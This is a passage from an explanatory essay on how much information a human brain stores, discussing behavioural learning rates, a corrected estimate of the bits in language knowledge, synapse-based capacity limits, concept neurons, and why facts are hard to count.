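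Memory competitions give similar rates. One record holder memorised 1,467 binary digits in five minutes, or 4.9 bits per second. Another memorised the order of a pack of cards in 12.74 seconds. A pack has about 2²²⁶ possible orders, so the rate was 17.7 bits per second. Landauer's figure for ordinary people is lower, as expected, because these competitors had exceptional memories and had to remember the material for only minutes.

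Zheng and Meister then imagined someone who takes in information at this pace day and night for 100 years:

10 × 3.16 billion seconds ≈ 3.2 × 10¹⁰ bits,

or just under 4 gigabytes. That is about 11 times as much as two bits per second over 70 years of waking hours. For inborn knowledge, which Landauer did not count, they added at most 0.8 gigabytes, the information in the whole human genome.

Zheng and Meister's 4-gigabyte ceiling depends on the learning rate they assume. They describe their imaginary learner as working at the limit of a card-memorising champion, but the champion's 17.7 bits per second would give 7 gigabytes. Their table also lists 28 to 45 bits per second for reading and 30 to 50 for recognising objects, and 50 bits per second would give about 20 gigabytes. People need sleep, however, and don't remember everything they read, so even 4 gigabytes is probably far more than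 anyone retains.

Zheng and Meister consider whether people with photographic memory might exceed the limit. They think such people would win every memory competition, but no winner memorises at anything like the required speed. They discuss one report of a person who could combine two patterns of 10,000 dots, one seen with each eye, on different days, into a single image with depth. This would have required memorising a pattern at about 100 bits per second. They doubt the report because no later study has supported it.

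A more serious objection is that the estimate of 10 bits per second leaves out some of the information the brain handles. As *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) explains, the rate counts only differences that change the outcome of a task. Pressing a key slightly harder adds nothing to a typist's rate because the text stays the same, though the same difference would change a pianist's music. The neuroscientist Britton Sauerbrei told The New York Times (2024) that the estimate also ignores the unconscious signals people use to stand, walk and recover from a trip, and that including them would give "a vastly higher bit rate". In 2025 he and Andrew Pruszynski published a reply, *The brain works at more than 10 bits per second*. Cook (2026) cites it in *On the molecular basis of enduring memory in neurons* but accepts the ceiling of 4 gigabytes.

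Sauerbrei's objection matters less for memory than for movement. A person who catches their balance briefly uses a lot of information but keeps almost none of it. Sauerbrei himself called the argument "pretty airtight" for conscious tasks and memories. Another neuroscientist, Anthony Zador, likewise described a speed limit on "our conscious thoughts" to Scientific American.

The ceiling would be too low if people also learned a great deal without paying attention. Zheng and Meister argue that they don't, using experiments in which kittens grew up surrounded by vertical stripes. The kittens saw lines within a range of about 40 degrees instead of the usual 180, and their brains partly adapted. Complete adaptation would have required only log₂(180/40) ≈ 2 bits. But the range of angles is unusually simple to learn. Learning to ride a bicycle or to follow an unfamiliar accent surely takes more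 than two bits, and there seems to be no good estimate of how much more.

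## The information needed to know a language

Mollica and Piantadosi estimated how much information an English-speaking adult has learned about the language: its sounds, its words and their meanings, how common each word is, and how words combine into sentences. Their best guess is 12.5 million bits, or about 1.5 megabytes. Word meanings make up 96 percent of this, at about 300 bits each. The total is about 1 percent of the billion bits Landauer estimated for a lifetime's memory.

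### Knowledge as uncertainty removed

A learner starts out unsure which of many possibilities is true of the language, and is less unsure after hearing people speak it. Mollica and Piantadosi treat the difference as the amount learned:

ΔH[R|D] = H[R] − H[R|D]

R is the thing to learn, such as the meaning of a word, and D is what the learner has heard. H[R] is the uncertainty about R before learning, and H[R|D] is the uncertainty that remains after hearing D. Both use the earlier formula for average information, Σ p log₂(1/p).

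Suppose a child hears the word "accordion" while looking at four unfamiliar instruments. If all four are equally likely, the uncertainty is log₂ 4 = 2 bits. Later, the child is 90 percent sure which instrument it is and divides the remaining 10 percent equally among the other three. That leaves 0.63 bits of uncertainty, so the child has learned 1.37 bits.

The child would have learned just as many bits by becoming 90 percent sure of the wrong instrument. The number of bits also depends on how many possibilities the child starts with. With eight instruments instead of four, the child would have begun with 3 bits of uncertainty and learned more from the same experience. The formula also leaves out the information a real learner would need to arrive at the list of possibilities.

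### The five parts

Mollica and Piantadosi call their method a Fermi calculation, a rough estimate meant to get the order of magnitude right. They assumed that an adult knows 40,000 distinct words and idioms, a round number within the range of published vocabulary estimates.

| Part | Lower bound (bits) | Best guess (bits) | Upper bound (bits) | How they got the best guess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
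| Phonemes | 375 | 750 | 1,500 | 50 phonemes × 15 bits |
| Word forms | 200,000 | 400,000 | 640,000 | 40,000 words × 10 bits |
| Word meanings | 553,809 | 12,000,000 | 40,000,000 | 40,000 words × 300 bits |
| Word frequency | 40,000 | 80,000 | 120,000 | 40,000 words × 2 bits |
| Syntax | 134 | 697 | 1,394 | 111 sentences, about 6 bits each |
| Total | 794,318 | 12,481,447 | 40,762,894 | |

The best guess averages 1,900 bits a day over 18 years. A child could take that in within 16 minutes at Landauer's rate of two bits per second.

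**Phonemes.** One cue that separates /p/ from /b/ is the delay between opening the lips and starting the voice. Mollica and Piantadosi assumed that a learner at first considers every delay from −200 to 200 milliseconds equally likely, which is log₂ 400 ≈ 8.6 bits of uncertainty. An adult expects a much narrower range for sounds like /p/, which reduces the uncertainty by about 3 bits. Other cues gave between 3 and 15 bits, and Mollica and Piantadosi settled on 15 bits for each phoneme.

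**Word forms.** To estimate how many bits it takes to remember the sounds of a word, they used statistical models that predict the sounds one at a time. A model that ignored the earlier sounds needed 43 bits per word, and one that used the previous three needed 16. Because the figure kept falling as the models improved, they guessed 10 bits.

The guess of 10 bits per word form is too low for the paper's method. If a model's probabilities for all possible word forms add up to 1, the average for 40,000 different forms is at least log₂ 40,000 ≈ 15.29 bits. Using 15.29 instead of 10 would add about 212,000 bits, less than 2 percent of the total.

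**Word frequency.** In an online experiment, 251 people chose the more common of two words and were right 76.6 percent of the time. Mollica and Piantadosi reasoned that people sort words into M levels of frequency and make a mistake whenever both words are on the same level, which happens with probability 1/M. An error rate of 23.4 percent then gives about four levels, or 2 bits per word.

However, someone who has to guess between two words on the same level will be right half the time. The error rate for M levels should therefore be 1/(2M), which gives about two levels, or 1.1 bits. People in the study also had trouble separating words within about five neighbouring frequency groups out of 20, which does point to four levels. Either way, word frequency makes up less than 1 percent of the total.

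**Syntax.** A listener must work out which words in a sentence belong together. In "Jill's sister cried", the first two words form a unit, while in "Bill met John" the last two do. A three-word sentence has only these two possible structures, so choosing between them takes one bit. An 11-word sentence has 16,796, so choosing among them takes 14 bits. Mollica and Piantadosi added up the bits for 111 textbook sentences that linguists had chosen to cover the main constructions of English, and got a total of 697 bits.

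Mollica and Piantadosi concluded that linguists who argue over how much of language is inborn have concentrated on syntax, the part that needs the least learning. They estimated that syntax takes 697 bits, about as much as two or three word meanings at 300 bits each. But that estimate covers only how words are grouped. If syntax also includes knowing whether each word is a noun, a verb or something else, even one bit per word would add 40,000 bits, though some of that may already be part of the word's meaning.

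### Bits per word meaning

Mollica and Piantadosi modeled word meanings as points in a space where similar meanings lie close together. Someone who has never heard the word "accordion" knows only that its meaning is somewhere in this space. The model represents that uncertainty as a Gaussian, a bell-shaped cloud, with a standard deviation of R. For someone who knows the word, the cloud is much smaller, with a standard deviation of r. It still has some width because the person may not be sure whether a concertina counts as an accordion.

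Mollica and Piantadosi estimated R and r from distances between words in WordNet, an electronic dictionary. For 10,000 random nouns, they took r as the distance to a near neighbour and R as the distance to either a typical word or the most remote one. They tried six combinations, such as the nearest neighbour with the most remote word, or the hundredth-nearest neighbour with the word at the median distance. Most results were between 0.5 and 2 bits per dimension, so they chose 1 bit.

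The number of dimensions came from elsewhere. In 1997, Landauer and Susan Dumais had represented word meanings with about 300 dimensions, and other work suggested between 100 and 500. The best guess is therefore

40,000 words × 300 dimensions × 1 bit = 12 million bits,

and the upper bound is 40,000 × 500 × 2 = 40 million bits. With the 20,000 to 70,000 named concepts estimated earlier from vocabulary, the best guess would range from 6 to 21 million bits.

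Combining distances from one source with dimensions from another is risky because random points in a space with hundreds of dimensions tend to be at similar distances from one another. The most distant word may therefore not be much farther away than a near neighbour. In that case, the number of bits per dimension would be lower than the estimate based on WordNet. But Mollica and Piantadosi point out that a person may know a word's meaning more precisely than the distance to its nearest neighbour implies, which would make the number higher.

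### A missing square

The published calculation also seems to contain a mistake. The standard formula for the entropy, or uncertainty, of a Gaussian with N independent dimensions and the same standard deviation σ in each is

H = (N/2) log₂(2πeσ²).

Going from R to r then removes N log₂(R/r) bits. The paper gives the same formula for one dimension, with σ squared. For many dimensions, it has log σ instead of the correct log σ², so the amount learned comes out as (N/2) log₂(R/r), half the correct value.

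This is easy to check with one dimension. Halving the cloud's width is like answering one yes-or-no question, so it should count as one bit, but the paper's formula for many dimensions gives half a bit. The preprint, *Humans store ∼ 1.5 megabytes during language acquisition*, has the same formula, so the publisher did not introduce the error.

| | As published | With the standard formula |
|---|---|---|
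| Best guess per word meaning | 300 bits | 600 bits |
| Best guess for all word meanings | 12 million bits | 24 million bits |
| Best guess for the whole language | 12.5 million bits (1.6 megabytes) | 24.5 million bits (3.1 megabytes) |
| Upper bound for the whole language | 40.8 million bits (5.1 megabytes) | 80.8 million bits (10.1 megabytes) |

The correction doubles Mollica and Piantadosi's best guess but doesn't change its order of magnitude, which is all they were trying to estimate. It also slightly strengthens their main conclusion, because word meanings now make up 98 percent of the total.

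### Matching words to ready-made concepts

The lower bound for word meanings does not use the space, so the missing square doesn't affect it. For this bound, Mollica and Piantadosi assumed that a child already has all 40,000 concepts, an extreme view they associate with the philosopher Jerry Fodor, and only has to learn which word goes with which concept.

The first word could go with any of 40,000 concepts, the second with any of the remaining 39,999, and so on. The number of possible matchings is 40,000 × 39,999 × … × 1, or 40,000!, and picking the right one takes

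log₂(40,000!) ≈ 553,809 bits.

Matching the first word to its concept takes 15.29 bits. Later matches take fewer because fewer unused concepts remain, so the average is 13.8 bits. This is enough to connect "dog" with the right concept, but it includes no information about dogs. Mollica and Piantadosi's best guess is 22 times as large as this result, or 43 times with the standard formula, although they found it surprising that the two were of a similar order of magnitude.

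No journal seems to have published a detailed critique of the paper, but the blog post *How much information is in a language?* criticises both of the paper's ways of estimating the information in word meanings. It argues that although a child might have concepts such as "mother", "water" or "hot" before learning the words, people need language to form many others. That is a good reason to doubt that 554,000 bits is close to the true amount, but not to reject it as a lower bound, since a child who also has to form the concepts must learn more.

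### What 300 bits can hold about a dog

Three hundred bits are far more than it takes to tell "dog" apart from 39,999 other words. They are enough to record roughly how close its meaning is to theirs, for example that it is close to "wolf", a little farther from "cat" and a long way from "justice".

Experiments with word vectors suggest how good such a description can be. A word vector is a list of numbers that a computer program calculates from text, so that words used in similar ways get similar numbers. Tissier, Gravier and Habrard (2018), in *Near-lossless Binarization of Word Embeddings*, started with three collections of vectors. Each vector had 300 numbers of 32 bits, or 9,600 bits per word. They compressed the vectors to as few as 64 bits each, then tested how well the short versions matched people's ratings of how similar two words are and how well they solved analogies about countries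 and currencies, such as "Paris is to France as Tokyo is to what?"

| Collection | Agreement with people's ratings (1 = same order): 9,600 bits | 256 bits | Analogies solved: 9,600 bits | 256 bits | 512 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| dict2vec | 0.75 | 0.70 | 60% | 27% | 30% |
| fastText | 0.81 | 0.76 | 38% | 18% | 25% |
| GloVe | 0.74 | 0.69 | 77% | 53% | 65% |

With 256 bits, the vectors' similarity scores kept most of their agreement with people's judgments, but the vectors gave correct answers to far fewer analogies. The single-bit operations that Tissier and colleagues had to use in place of ordinary addition and subtraction probably don't explain the loss, because the 256-bit results were slightly worse still when they converted the codes back to ordinary numbers and used normal arithmetic.

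Lam (2018), in *Word2Bits*, got better results by training vectors with only one or two bits per number from the start. Vectors of 800 bits did better than uncompressed ones on most similarity tests but worse on analogies. Vectors of about 1,600 bits matched the uncompressed ones on one set of analogies but still did worse on another. A more efficient code might need fewer bits, so these experiments do not establish a minimum for people. They suggest that 300 bits, or even 600, capture which words are similar better than exactly how they are related.

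A person could also use the 300 bits to store a list of typical features. Antal and de Almeida's participants produced an average of 22 features for each living thing. Choosing 22 features from a hypothetical set of 1,000 would take about 149 bits. So "has fur", "barks" and 20 others would fit easily, provided the person already knew what fur and barking are.

The list is too small to hold most of what people know about dogs. At 46 bits per fact, 300 bits would hold only about six of the sixty facts in the earlier example of one pet. The list also leaves out what a person needs to recognise a dachshund from behind, or to tell a playful bark from an angry one. Mollica and Piantadosi didn't need to include any of this because they were estimating knowledge of language, so their 1.5 megabytes doesn't measure a person's knowledge of the world.

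### What the total leaves out

The total omits even some knowledge of word meaning. As the blog post points out, the estimate doesn't count the information needed to store the dimensions themselves or what they mean. Knowing that "dog" has a 1 on dimension 47 is useless without knowing what dimension 47 stands for.

The system built by Tissier and colleagues needs a table of 256 × 300 numbers to turn 256-bit codes back into vectors. At 32 bits per number, the table takes about 2.5 million bits, which would add roughly a fifth to the 12 million bits for word meanings. But the table only converts one set of numbers into another. A person also has to connect "red" with a colour and "bark" with a sound, and nobody seems to have estimated how many bits that takes.

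Mollica and Piantadosi themselves list several kinds of linguistic knowledge they left out:

- which words are likely to follow one another
- how people use context to understand what a speaker means
- how sentences fit together in a conversation or text
- the rhythm and melody of speech
- how particular people talk, including their accents

For some of these, such as the use of context, nobody has defined the possibilities well enough to calculate how much uncertainty a learner removes. Others involve overlapping knowledge. Someone who knows that "Mary walks" is a likely phrase has little left to learn about "John walks", and may know both just from understanding "walk". Adding up the bits for every likely phrase would count the same knowledge many times.

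## Upper limits from synapses and neurons

To calculate the brain's hardware capacity, researchers usually assume that it stores memories in the strength of its synapses, meaning how strongly each one passes on a signal:

capacity in bits = number of synapses × log₂(number of distinguishable strengths)

A synapse that can only be weak or strong holds one bit. Scientific American's *New Estimate Boosts the Human Brain's Memory Capacity 10-Fold* puts the number of synapses in the human brain at about 100 trillion (10¹⁴), which could hold 12.5 terabytes at one bit each. That is 100,000 times Landauer's estimate of what a person remembers from a lifetime.

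### From nerve impulses to synapses

One of the highest early figures, about 10²⁰ bits, came from the mathematician John von Neumann. Merkle describes it as an estimate of all the impulses the brain conducts in a lifetime. Von Neumann assumed that 10 billion nerve cells each take in 14 bits a second for 60 years, and that the brain never truly erases anything:

14 × 10¹⁰ × 2 × 10⁹ seconds = 2.8 × 10²⁰ bits.

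Nerve cells pass signals on to one another, so this calculation counts the same information again at every step. If the total were spread over 10¹⁴ synapses, each would have to hold 2.8 million bits. Merkle thought the total was almost certainly too large.

In *Artificial Stupidity*, Trazzi and Yampolskiy (2020) cite a lower range of 10¹⁰ to 10¹⁵ bits from Turing's *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950). The bottom of that range is ten times Landauer's estimate. The top equals one bit per synapse at the highest count Merkle reports, from a range of 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ synapses. Trazzi and Yampolskiy assume 10¹⁴ synapses with one bit each, but note that some synapses may hold several bits and that synapses are not completely independent.

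### How finely the brain sets a synapse

How many strengths a synapse can have depends on how precisely the brain sets them. The ideal way to measure that precision would be to give two synapses exactly the same history of signals and see how similar they became. *Nanoconnectomic upper bound on the variability of synaptic plasticity* (Bartol, Bromer and colleagues, 2015) reports pairs of synapses that already shared the same history.

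A nerve cell sends signals along a fibre called an axon and receives them on branches called dendrites. Many synapses sit on spines, tiny knobs on the dendrite, and a stronger synapse usually has a larger spine head. Sometimes one axon connects to the same dendrite twice, so both synapses get the same signals. If the brain sets spine sizes precisely, the two spine heads should be nearly equal in size.

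Bartol and colleagues used electron microscope images of thin slices to reconstruct a block of rat hippocampus, a region important for forming new memories. The block measured 6 by 6 by 5 micrometres and contained 287 complete spines, but only ten suitable pairs. Seven more pairs came from two other rats.

For each pair, the researchers divided the standard deviation of the two volumes by their average. The median was 8.3 percent. When one axon connected to two different dendrites, the figure was 39 percent, and the spines were no more alike than spines picked at random.

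The number of bits then follows in three steps:

1. The largest spine head had about 60 times the volume of the smallest.
2. The researchers spaced the sizes so that an observer would assign a spine to the right one 69 percent of the time. With a scatter of 8.3 percent, each size has to be about 17 percent larger than the one before.
3. About 26 such steps fit into a 60-fold range, and log₂ 26 ≈ 4.7 bits.

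The 69 percent standard is lenient, because the observer would still put nearly a third of spines in a neighbouring size. Allowing for those errors, a single reading of a spine's size would provide about 3.5 bits. But Bartol and colleagues regard 4.7 bits as a minimum, because errors in their measurements may have made the pairs look less alike than they were.

Samavat, Bartol and colleagues (2024), in *Synaptic Information Storage Capacity Measured With Information Theory*, reanalysed the main block. They sorted 288 spine heads by size and started a new group whenever the next spine differed too much from the smallest in the current group. This gave 24 sizes, with a standard error of 5.4. Each synapse would hold 4.59 bits if all 24 sizes were equally common, but some were more common than others, which lowered the figure to 4.1 bits.

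The new method is less affected by unusual spines. Adding one very large spine from an earlier study raises the number of sizes from 24 to 25, whereas the 2015 method would give 39. Even 39 sizes, however, correspond to only 5.3 bits.

The two papers also report different scatter within pairs. The 2024 figure is 12 percent, about 1.4 times the 2015 figure. This ratio is close to √2, the ratio between the two common formulas for the standard deviation of two numbers, so the difference may come mostly from the choice of formula. The samples also differed, with ten pairs instead of 17. Putting 12 percent into the 2015 calculation gives about 19 sizes, or 4.2 bits.

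So four to five bits seems a fair estimate for these synapses. It may not apply to every synapse in a human brain, because the data come from one part of the hippocampus in a few rats. The figure can also change with experience. *Long-Term Potentiation Produces a Sustained Expansion of Synaptic Information Storage Capacity* used the newer method on another part of the rat hippocampus and found that capacity per synapse rose after stimulation that strengthens synapses.

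### The 2.5 petabytes

Popular articles often say that the brain can hold 2.5 petabytes, or 2.5 million gigabytes. The claim goes back at least to *What Is the Memory Capacity of the Human Brain?*, a 2010 magazine column in which the psychologist Paul Reber answered a reader's question. He started with about one billion neurons, each with about 1,000 connections, or roughly a trillion connections in all. He wrote that neurons combine to store many memories at a time, "exponentially increasing" capacity to about 2.5 petabytes.

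The column gives no calculation linking a trillion connections to 2.5 petabytes (2 × 10¹⁶ bits). Each connection would have to store 20,000 bits. Even with 10¹⁴ synapses, each would have to store 200 bits.

Combining neurons does not solve this problem. The number of possible settings grows exponentially as switches are added, so a trillion two-way switches have 2 to the power of a trillion settings. But the number of bits is the logarithm of the number of settings, which is still a trillion. Reber also compared 2.5 petabytes to three million hours of television, which is about right for video but is not evidence of how much the brain can store.

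The table shows what the range of synapse counts would give, in terabytes (a petabyte is 1,000 terabytes):

| Number of synapses | 1 bit each | 4.7 bits each |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹³ | 1.25 | 5.9 |
| 10¹⁴ | 12.5 | 59 |
| 10¹⁵ | 125 | 590 |

None of these totals reaches one petabyte. The Dish's *The Human Mind's Raw Capacity* (2012) quotes an estimate of 100 terabytes for 100 trillion connections, which requires each connection to store one byte, or eight bits.

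The 2015 study led to another petabyte claim. Terrence Sejnowski, the study's co-senior author, said in the Kavli Foundation's *Memory Capacity of the Brain is 10 Times More Than Previously Thought* that the results raised conservative estimates tenfold, to "at least a petabyte". At 4.7 bits per synapse, storing a petabyte would take 1.7 × 10¹⁵ synapses, more than the highest count in the table.

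The factor of ten is doubtful too. According to the Salk Institute's *Memory capacity of brain is 10 times more than previously thought*, researchers had previously assumed one to two bits per synapse, so 4.7 bits is between two and five times the earlier figure. Scientific American compares the 26 sizes with an earlier model's three. That is nearly nine times as many sizes, but it only triples the number of bits.

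### Why people remember so much less

At 4.7 bits each, 10¹⁴ synapses could store at most 59 terabytes, about 470,000 times Landauer's estimate of 10⁹ bits. Ten times as many synapses could store nearly five million times his estimate. Nobody could learn enough to fill even the smaller capacity, because at the 10 bits a second that Zheng and Meister estimate for human behaviour, it would take about 1.5 million years. Reber likewise told Scientific American that "it doesn't matter" how large the capacity is.

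A slow learning rate explains why people don't fill their brain's storage capacity, but not why the brain has so much of it. Some of the capacity is probably unusable because synapses are noisy, and many signals that arrive at a synapse have no effect on the receiving cell. Bartol and colleagues calculated that if a synapse responds to one signal in ten, the brain would have to average about 1,300 signals to set the synapse's size as precisely as they observed. At one signal a second, that would take about 22 minutes. They also point out that a synapse's strength can't be determined from a single signal.

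An ideal observer who could measure every synapse directly would avoid this noise, but the brain has to retrieve memories through the activity of its own cells. *Structural Synaptic Plasticity Has High Memory Capacity and Can Explain Graded Amnesia* makes this distinction and treats a count of possible synaptic states as a limit for the ideal observer, which is separate from what a network can store and safely retrieve.

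New memories can also overwrite old ones. Suppose each new memory resets a random 10 percent of a group of synapses. After 50 more memories, only 0.5 percent of the synapses that stored the first one still keep their settings from it. If each memory resets only 1 percent, 61 percent of the first memory's synapses keep their settings, but that memory used a tenth as many synapses. Old memories therefore last longer if each new one uses fewer synapses or changes them less.

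*Optimal Learning Rules for Discrete Synapses* analysed this trade-off for synapses with up to about eight strengths. Extra strengths hardly increased the information stored per synapse in small groups of synapses. They helped in large groups, but the information per synapse fell as the group grew. So a synapse with 26 possible strengths does not necessarily add 4.7 bits to what a person can remember.

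Redundancy takes up more of the capacity, because a memory that depended on one synapse would disappear if that synapse did. Many synapses also do other work, such as controlling breathing or detecting visual edges. Others store skills that Landauer's tests did not cover.

Together, these reasons could easily account for the whole gap. For example, suppose that 1 percent of 10¹⁴ synapses store the kind of knowledge Landauer measured, that each contributes a tenth of a bit, and that the brain keeps the equivalent of 100 copies of everything. That leaves 10⁹ bits. These three numbers are invented, and many other combinations would give the same result.

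Landauer speculated that people can retrieve facts flexibly and creatively because their brains' hardware capacity is much larger than the amount they need to store. For example, someone can arrive at "penguins cannot fly" from a question about penguins, birds or animals that swim. A brain that stored the fact once, in the most compact form, might have to search for it, while one with spare capacity could keep a separate route to it from each starting point. This idea is hard to test without knowing how the brain stores facts.

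The hardware limit could also be too low, since it counts only the strengths of synapses. The brain may also store information in the locations of new synapses. A choice among 1,000 possible locations would store about 10 bits, twice as much as a synapse's strength. Legéndy (2016), in *Synaptic and extrasynaptic traces of long-term memory*, points out that patterns of synapses change considerably within hours, although people keep some memories for decades. He argues that the brain must therefore have a molecular backup, which a count of synapses would miss.

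### How many neurons serve one concept

Recordings from single neurons give a different kind of estimate. In some patients, researchers have found neurons that respond to several pictures of one celebrity but to none of about 100 other pictures. A neuron that does not respond to 100 pictures might still respond to 1 percent of everything the person knows, so these recordings don't show that each concept has its own neuron, which neuroscientists call a "grandmother cell".

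Waydo, Kraskov and colleagues, in *Sparse Representation in the Human Medial Temporal Lobe* (2006), estimated the share of things to which a typical neuron responds. They recorded from 1,425 neurons or small groups of neurons in the medial temporal lobes of 11 patients, a region that includes the hippocampus. In an average session, the patient saw 88 pictures while electrodes recorded 42 neurons.

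The researchers began by treating every share from 0 to 100 percent as equally likely, and then calculated which shares best fitted the responses in each session. The average estimate was 0.54 percent when they counted only very strong responses, and 1.2 percent with a looser standard. They combined the lower figure with two outside numbers, about a billion neurons in this region and Biederman's estimate of the objects a person recognises, which they gave as 10,000 to 30,000:

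- 0.54% × 1 billion neurons ≈ 5 million neurons for each object
- 0.54% × 10,000 to 30,000 objects ≈ 50 to 150 objects for each neuron

The number of neurons per object does not depend on how many objects a person knows, so each neuron responds to more objects when a person knows more. If a person knows the 20,000 to 70,000 named concepts estimated from vocabulary, each neuron would respond to about 110 to 380 of them.

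Waydo and colleagues' model overestimated how many neurons would respond to the pictures, although they thought it fitted the data very well. It predicted that about 16 neurons per session would respond to at least one picture, but on average only eight did. Its prediction for the number of pictures that drew a response was close, at 18 compared with the 16 observed. Some neurons may therefore respond to far more things than others, in which case the average describes few of them well.

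The true share may also be lower than 0.54 percent, because electrodes miss neurons that stay silent throughout a session and because the patients saw many familiar people and places, which may cause more responses than unfamiliar ones. Waydo and colleagues considered that the neurons might signal how familiar or recent something is. Each neuron might then respond to only one or a few of the perhaps hundreds of things the memory system is tracking at the time, though each of those things would still activate millions of neurons.

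### Reading a brain one cell at a time

If these estimates are roughly right, a single neuron would rarely respond to only one concept. For a person who knows 30,000 objects, each neuron would respond to about 160 of them. If a second neuron that responds to an unrelated set also fired, only about one object would fit both, so small groups of neurons can be much more informative than individual cells.

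Finding out what a neuron responds to is harder. A neuron that responds to 0.54 percent of pictures has a 62 percent chance of responding to none of the 88 shown in an average session. Showing all 30,000 objects once, for a second each, would take more than eight hours, and one showing might not be enough. *Single-cell recordings in the human medial temporal lobe* describes a neuron that responded very selectively to a picture of Stonehenge, but 55 percent of its recorded impulses came during other pictures or between trials.

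A neuron's firing also depends on what the person is thinking about. In *Concept neurons in the human medial temporal lobe flexibly represent abstract relations*, Bausch, Niediek and colleagues (2021) studied 61 neurons that responded to particular concepts. When patients had to compare a picture with a neuron's preferred concept, 33 of the neurons also fired for pictures of other things. A neuron that responds to dogs might therefore fire when the patient compares a picture of a cat with a dog.

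Examining synapses one at a time has a similar problem. *Quantifying information stored in synaptic connections rather than in firing activities* found synergistic interactions among synapses in a model network, meaning that a group of synapses can carry information that its members don't carry separately.

However, an inspector might not need to record every neuron. If 0.54 percent of neurons respond to each concept, a random sample of 1,000 would contain about five that respond to any given concept, and would miss the concept completely less than 1 percent of the time. Thomas Reber, Bausch and colleagues tested a version of this approach in *Representation of abstract semantic knowledge in populations of human single neurons* (2019). They recorded 4,917 neurons or small groups of neurons in 25 patients, who looked at 100 pictures from ten categories. A program trained on the combined activity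 could identify the category of pictures it had not been trained on. But identifying one of ten categories takes only 3.3 bits, compared with 14.9 bits for one of 30,000 objects.

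## Estimating the number of facts a person knows

Nobody seems to have published a full count of the facts one person knows. Indirect methods suggest that a middle-aged adult has stored between 200,000 and 5 million facts, not counting those the person could work out.

### Why facts are harder to count than words

Vocabulary researchers can estimate how many words a person knows by testing them on a sample from a dictionary and scaling up the result. This doesn't work for facts because there is no complete list of them. Someone who correctly answers 60 of 100 quiz questions knows 60 percent of the answers on that quiz, but there is no total number of facts to multiply by.

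A count also needs a rule for how sure a person has to be. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) describes a woman who is almost certain that she is eating a tomato, takes for granted that her son is at school, and only conjectures that Stalin started out as a spy for the Tsar. A strict count would include only the first belief, while a loose count would include all three.

Personal memories are hard to separate from one another. In Scientific American's *Too Hard For Science?*, the sleep researcher Robert Stickgold gives the example of someone who remembers going grocery shopping. The person may add what they bought, how they chose it and how they paid when asked for more, and Stickgold wonders whether that is one memory or five. He doubts that the brain contains discrete memories at all, since the same synapses may take part in hundreds of them. This overlap is a reason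 not to look for one physical record per fact, but researchers can still count the facts a person can state.

The largest problem is that people can infer facts they have never stored. Nearly everyone, if asked, would agree that zebras in the wild do not wear overcoats, but few people can have stored this fact, because few have ever thought about it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Daniel Dennett used this example in 1977 to argue that people believe a million such things. Inference affects almost everything a person would agree to, whereas vocabulary researchers face a milder form of the problem, with words like "effortless" that people can work out from "effort".

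### Tacit belief

Philosophers call a belief tacit if a person would accept it at once but has not stored it. How many beliefs someone has depends on whether a theory counts tacit beliefs.

Most philosophers of mind broadly accept representationalism, the view that to believe something is normally to have a representation of it in the mind, perhaps as a sentence in an inner language. Schwitzgebel (2025), in *Representational Realism and the Problem of Tacit Belief*, tests this view with the example of Cynthia, who has a few beers in her fridge. She presumably believes that there are fewer than 100 bottles, fewer than 101, fewer than 102 and so on, so she would have infinitely many beliefs. Representationalists reply that she stores only a few core beliefs, such as that there are four bottles of Lucky Lager in the fridge door, and quickly derives the rest.

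Even without the endless numbers, Cynthia has a great many beliefs about the beer. She could describe its location as the fridge door, the fridge or the kitchen, and its brand, price and container just as variously. Schwitzgebel imagines nine such variables with ten values each:

10⁹ = 1 billion beliefs.

If she had stored only 1 percent of the billion facts, that would still be 10 million records about some beer, which he finds absurd. At the other extreme, she could store only nine facts, the most precise value of each variable, and derive the rest using general knowledge, such as that Lucky Lager is a beer.

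On this view, the number of stored facts is finite but the number of tacit ones is indefinite. For example, someone who knows that a number is divisible by 3 only if the sum of its digits is divisible by 3 can quickly work out that 112 is not, because 1 + 1 + 2 = 4. Schwitzgebel thinks it would be wrong to say that the person believed this before doing the sum, but no particular speed of derivation separates what people already believe from what they are able to discover.

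Other philosophers think that people store some knowledge in a form more like a map. A map of 100 towns needs two coordinates per town, or 200 numbers, and from these a person can work out 100 × 99 / 2 = 4,950 distances. Moving one town changes 99 of those distances at once. This fits the way people seem to update many beliefs without effort, though the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that maps can't easily represent contradictory beliefs or vague ones, such as the belief that there are some lakes east of a mountain. If a person's knowledge of geography is a map, the 200 coordinates are a better measure of its size than the 4,950 facts.

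Dispositionalists, including Schwitzgebel, identify a belief with a pattern in what a person tends to do, say and feel. For example, Cynthia believes there is beer in the fridge if she would go there when she wanted one and would be surprised to find none. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science compares beliefs on this view to personality traits, which need not correspond to any single state in the mind. A researcher could count how many statements on a list Cynthia believes, but longer lists would give higher counts, with no limit. Dispositionalists can agree that her brain stores a definite amount of information, but they would not expect it to divide into one record per belief.

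The stored records could also outnumber the facts. Some psychologists and philosophers think the mind keeps beliefs in separate fragments, and that several fragments can hold copies of the same belief. A nurse might store what aspirin does twice, once with what she knows about her patients and again with what she knows about her father. Eliminativists hold that beliefs don't exist, which would make the count zero.

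Of these theories, only representationalism gives a finite number of facts to estimate, but nobody has a reliable test for which facts a person has stored. Schwitzgebel suggests comparing how fast people answer different questions, but doubts this would work, because some answers take longer for other reasons.

Early research on semantic memory supports his doubt. In 1969 Allan Collins and Ross Quillian timed people as they judged sentences such as "A canary can sing", "A canary can fly" and "A canary has skin". They proposed that people store singing with canaries, flying with birds and skin with animals, so the later sentences require more steps of inference. Each step seemed to add about 75 milliseconds. But in 1972 Carol Conrad found that people describing a canary mention singing much more readily than skin. When she allowed for this, the number of steps made little difference. A slow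 answer may therefore come from inference or from a stored fact that is hard to retrieve.

### Properties per concept

One way to estimate how many facts a person knows is to ask people what they know about a sample of concepts, then multiply the average number of facts per concept by the number of concepts a person knows. Psychologists have collected such descriptions for decades, mostly to study how people categorise things.

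Ken McRae and colleagues published the best-known collection in 2005. About 30 people listed properties for each of 541 living and nonliving things, and the researchers kept a property if at least five people had mentioned it. This left about 7,260 pairs of a thing and a property, or 13.4 properties per thing. Antal and de Almeida's averages for drawings were similar: 13.8 with the same cutoff, and 22 for living things when three mentions were enough. Multiplying by the 20,000 to 70,000 named concepts estimated from vocabulary gives

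- 13.4 × 20,000 to 70,000 ≈ 270,000 to 940,000 facts
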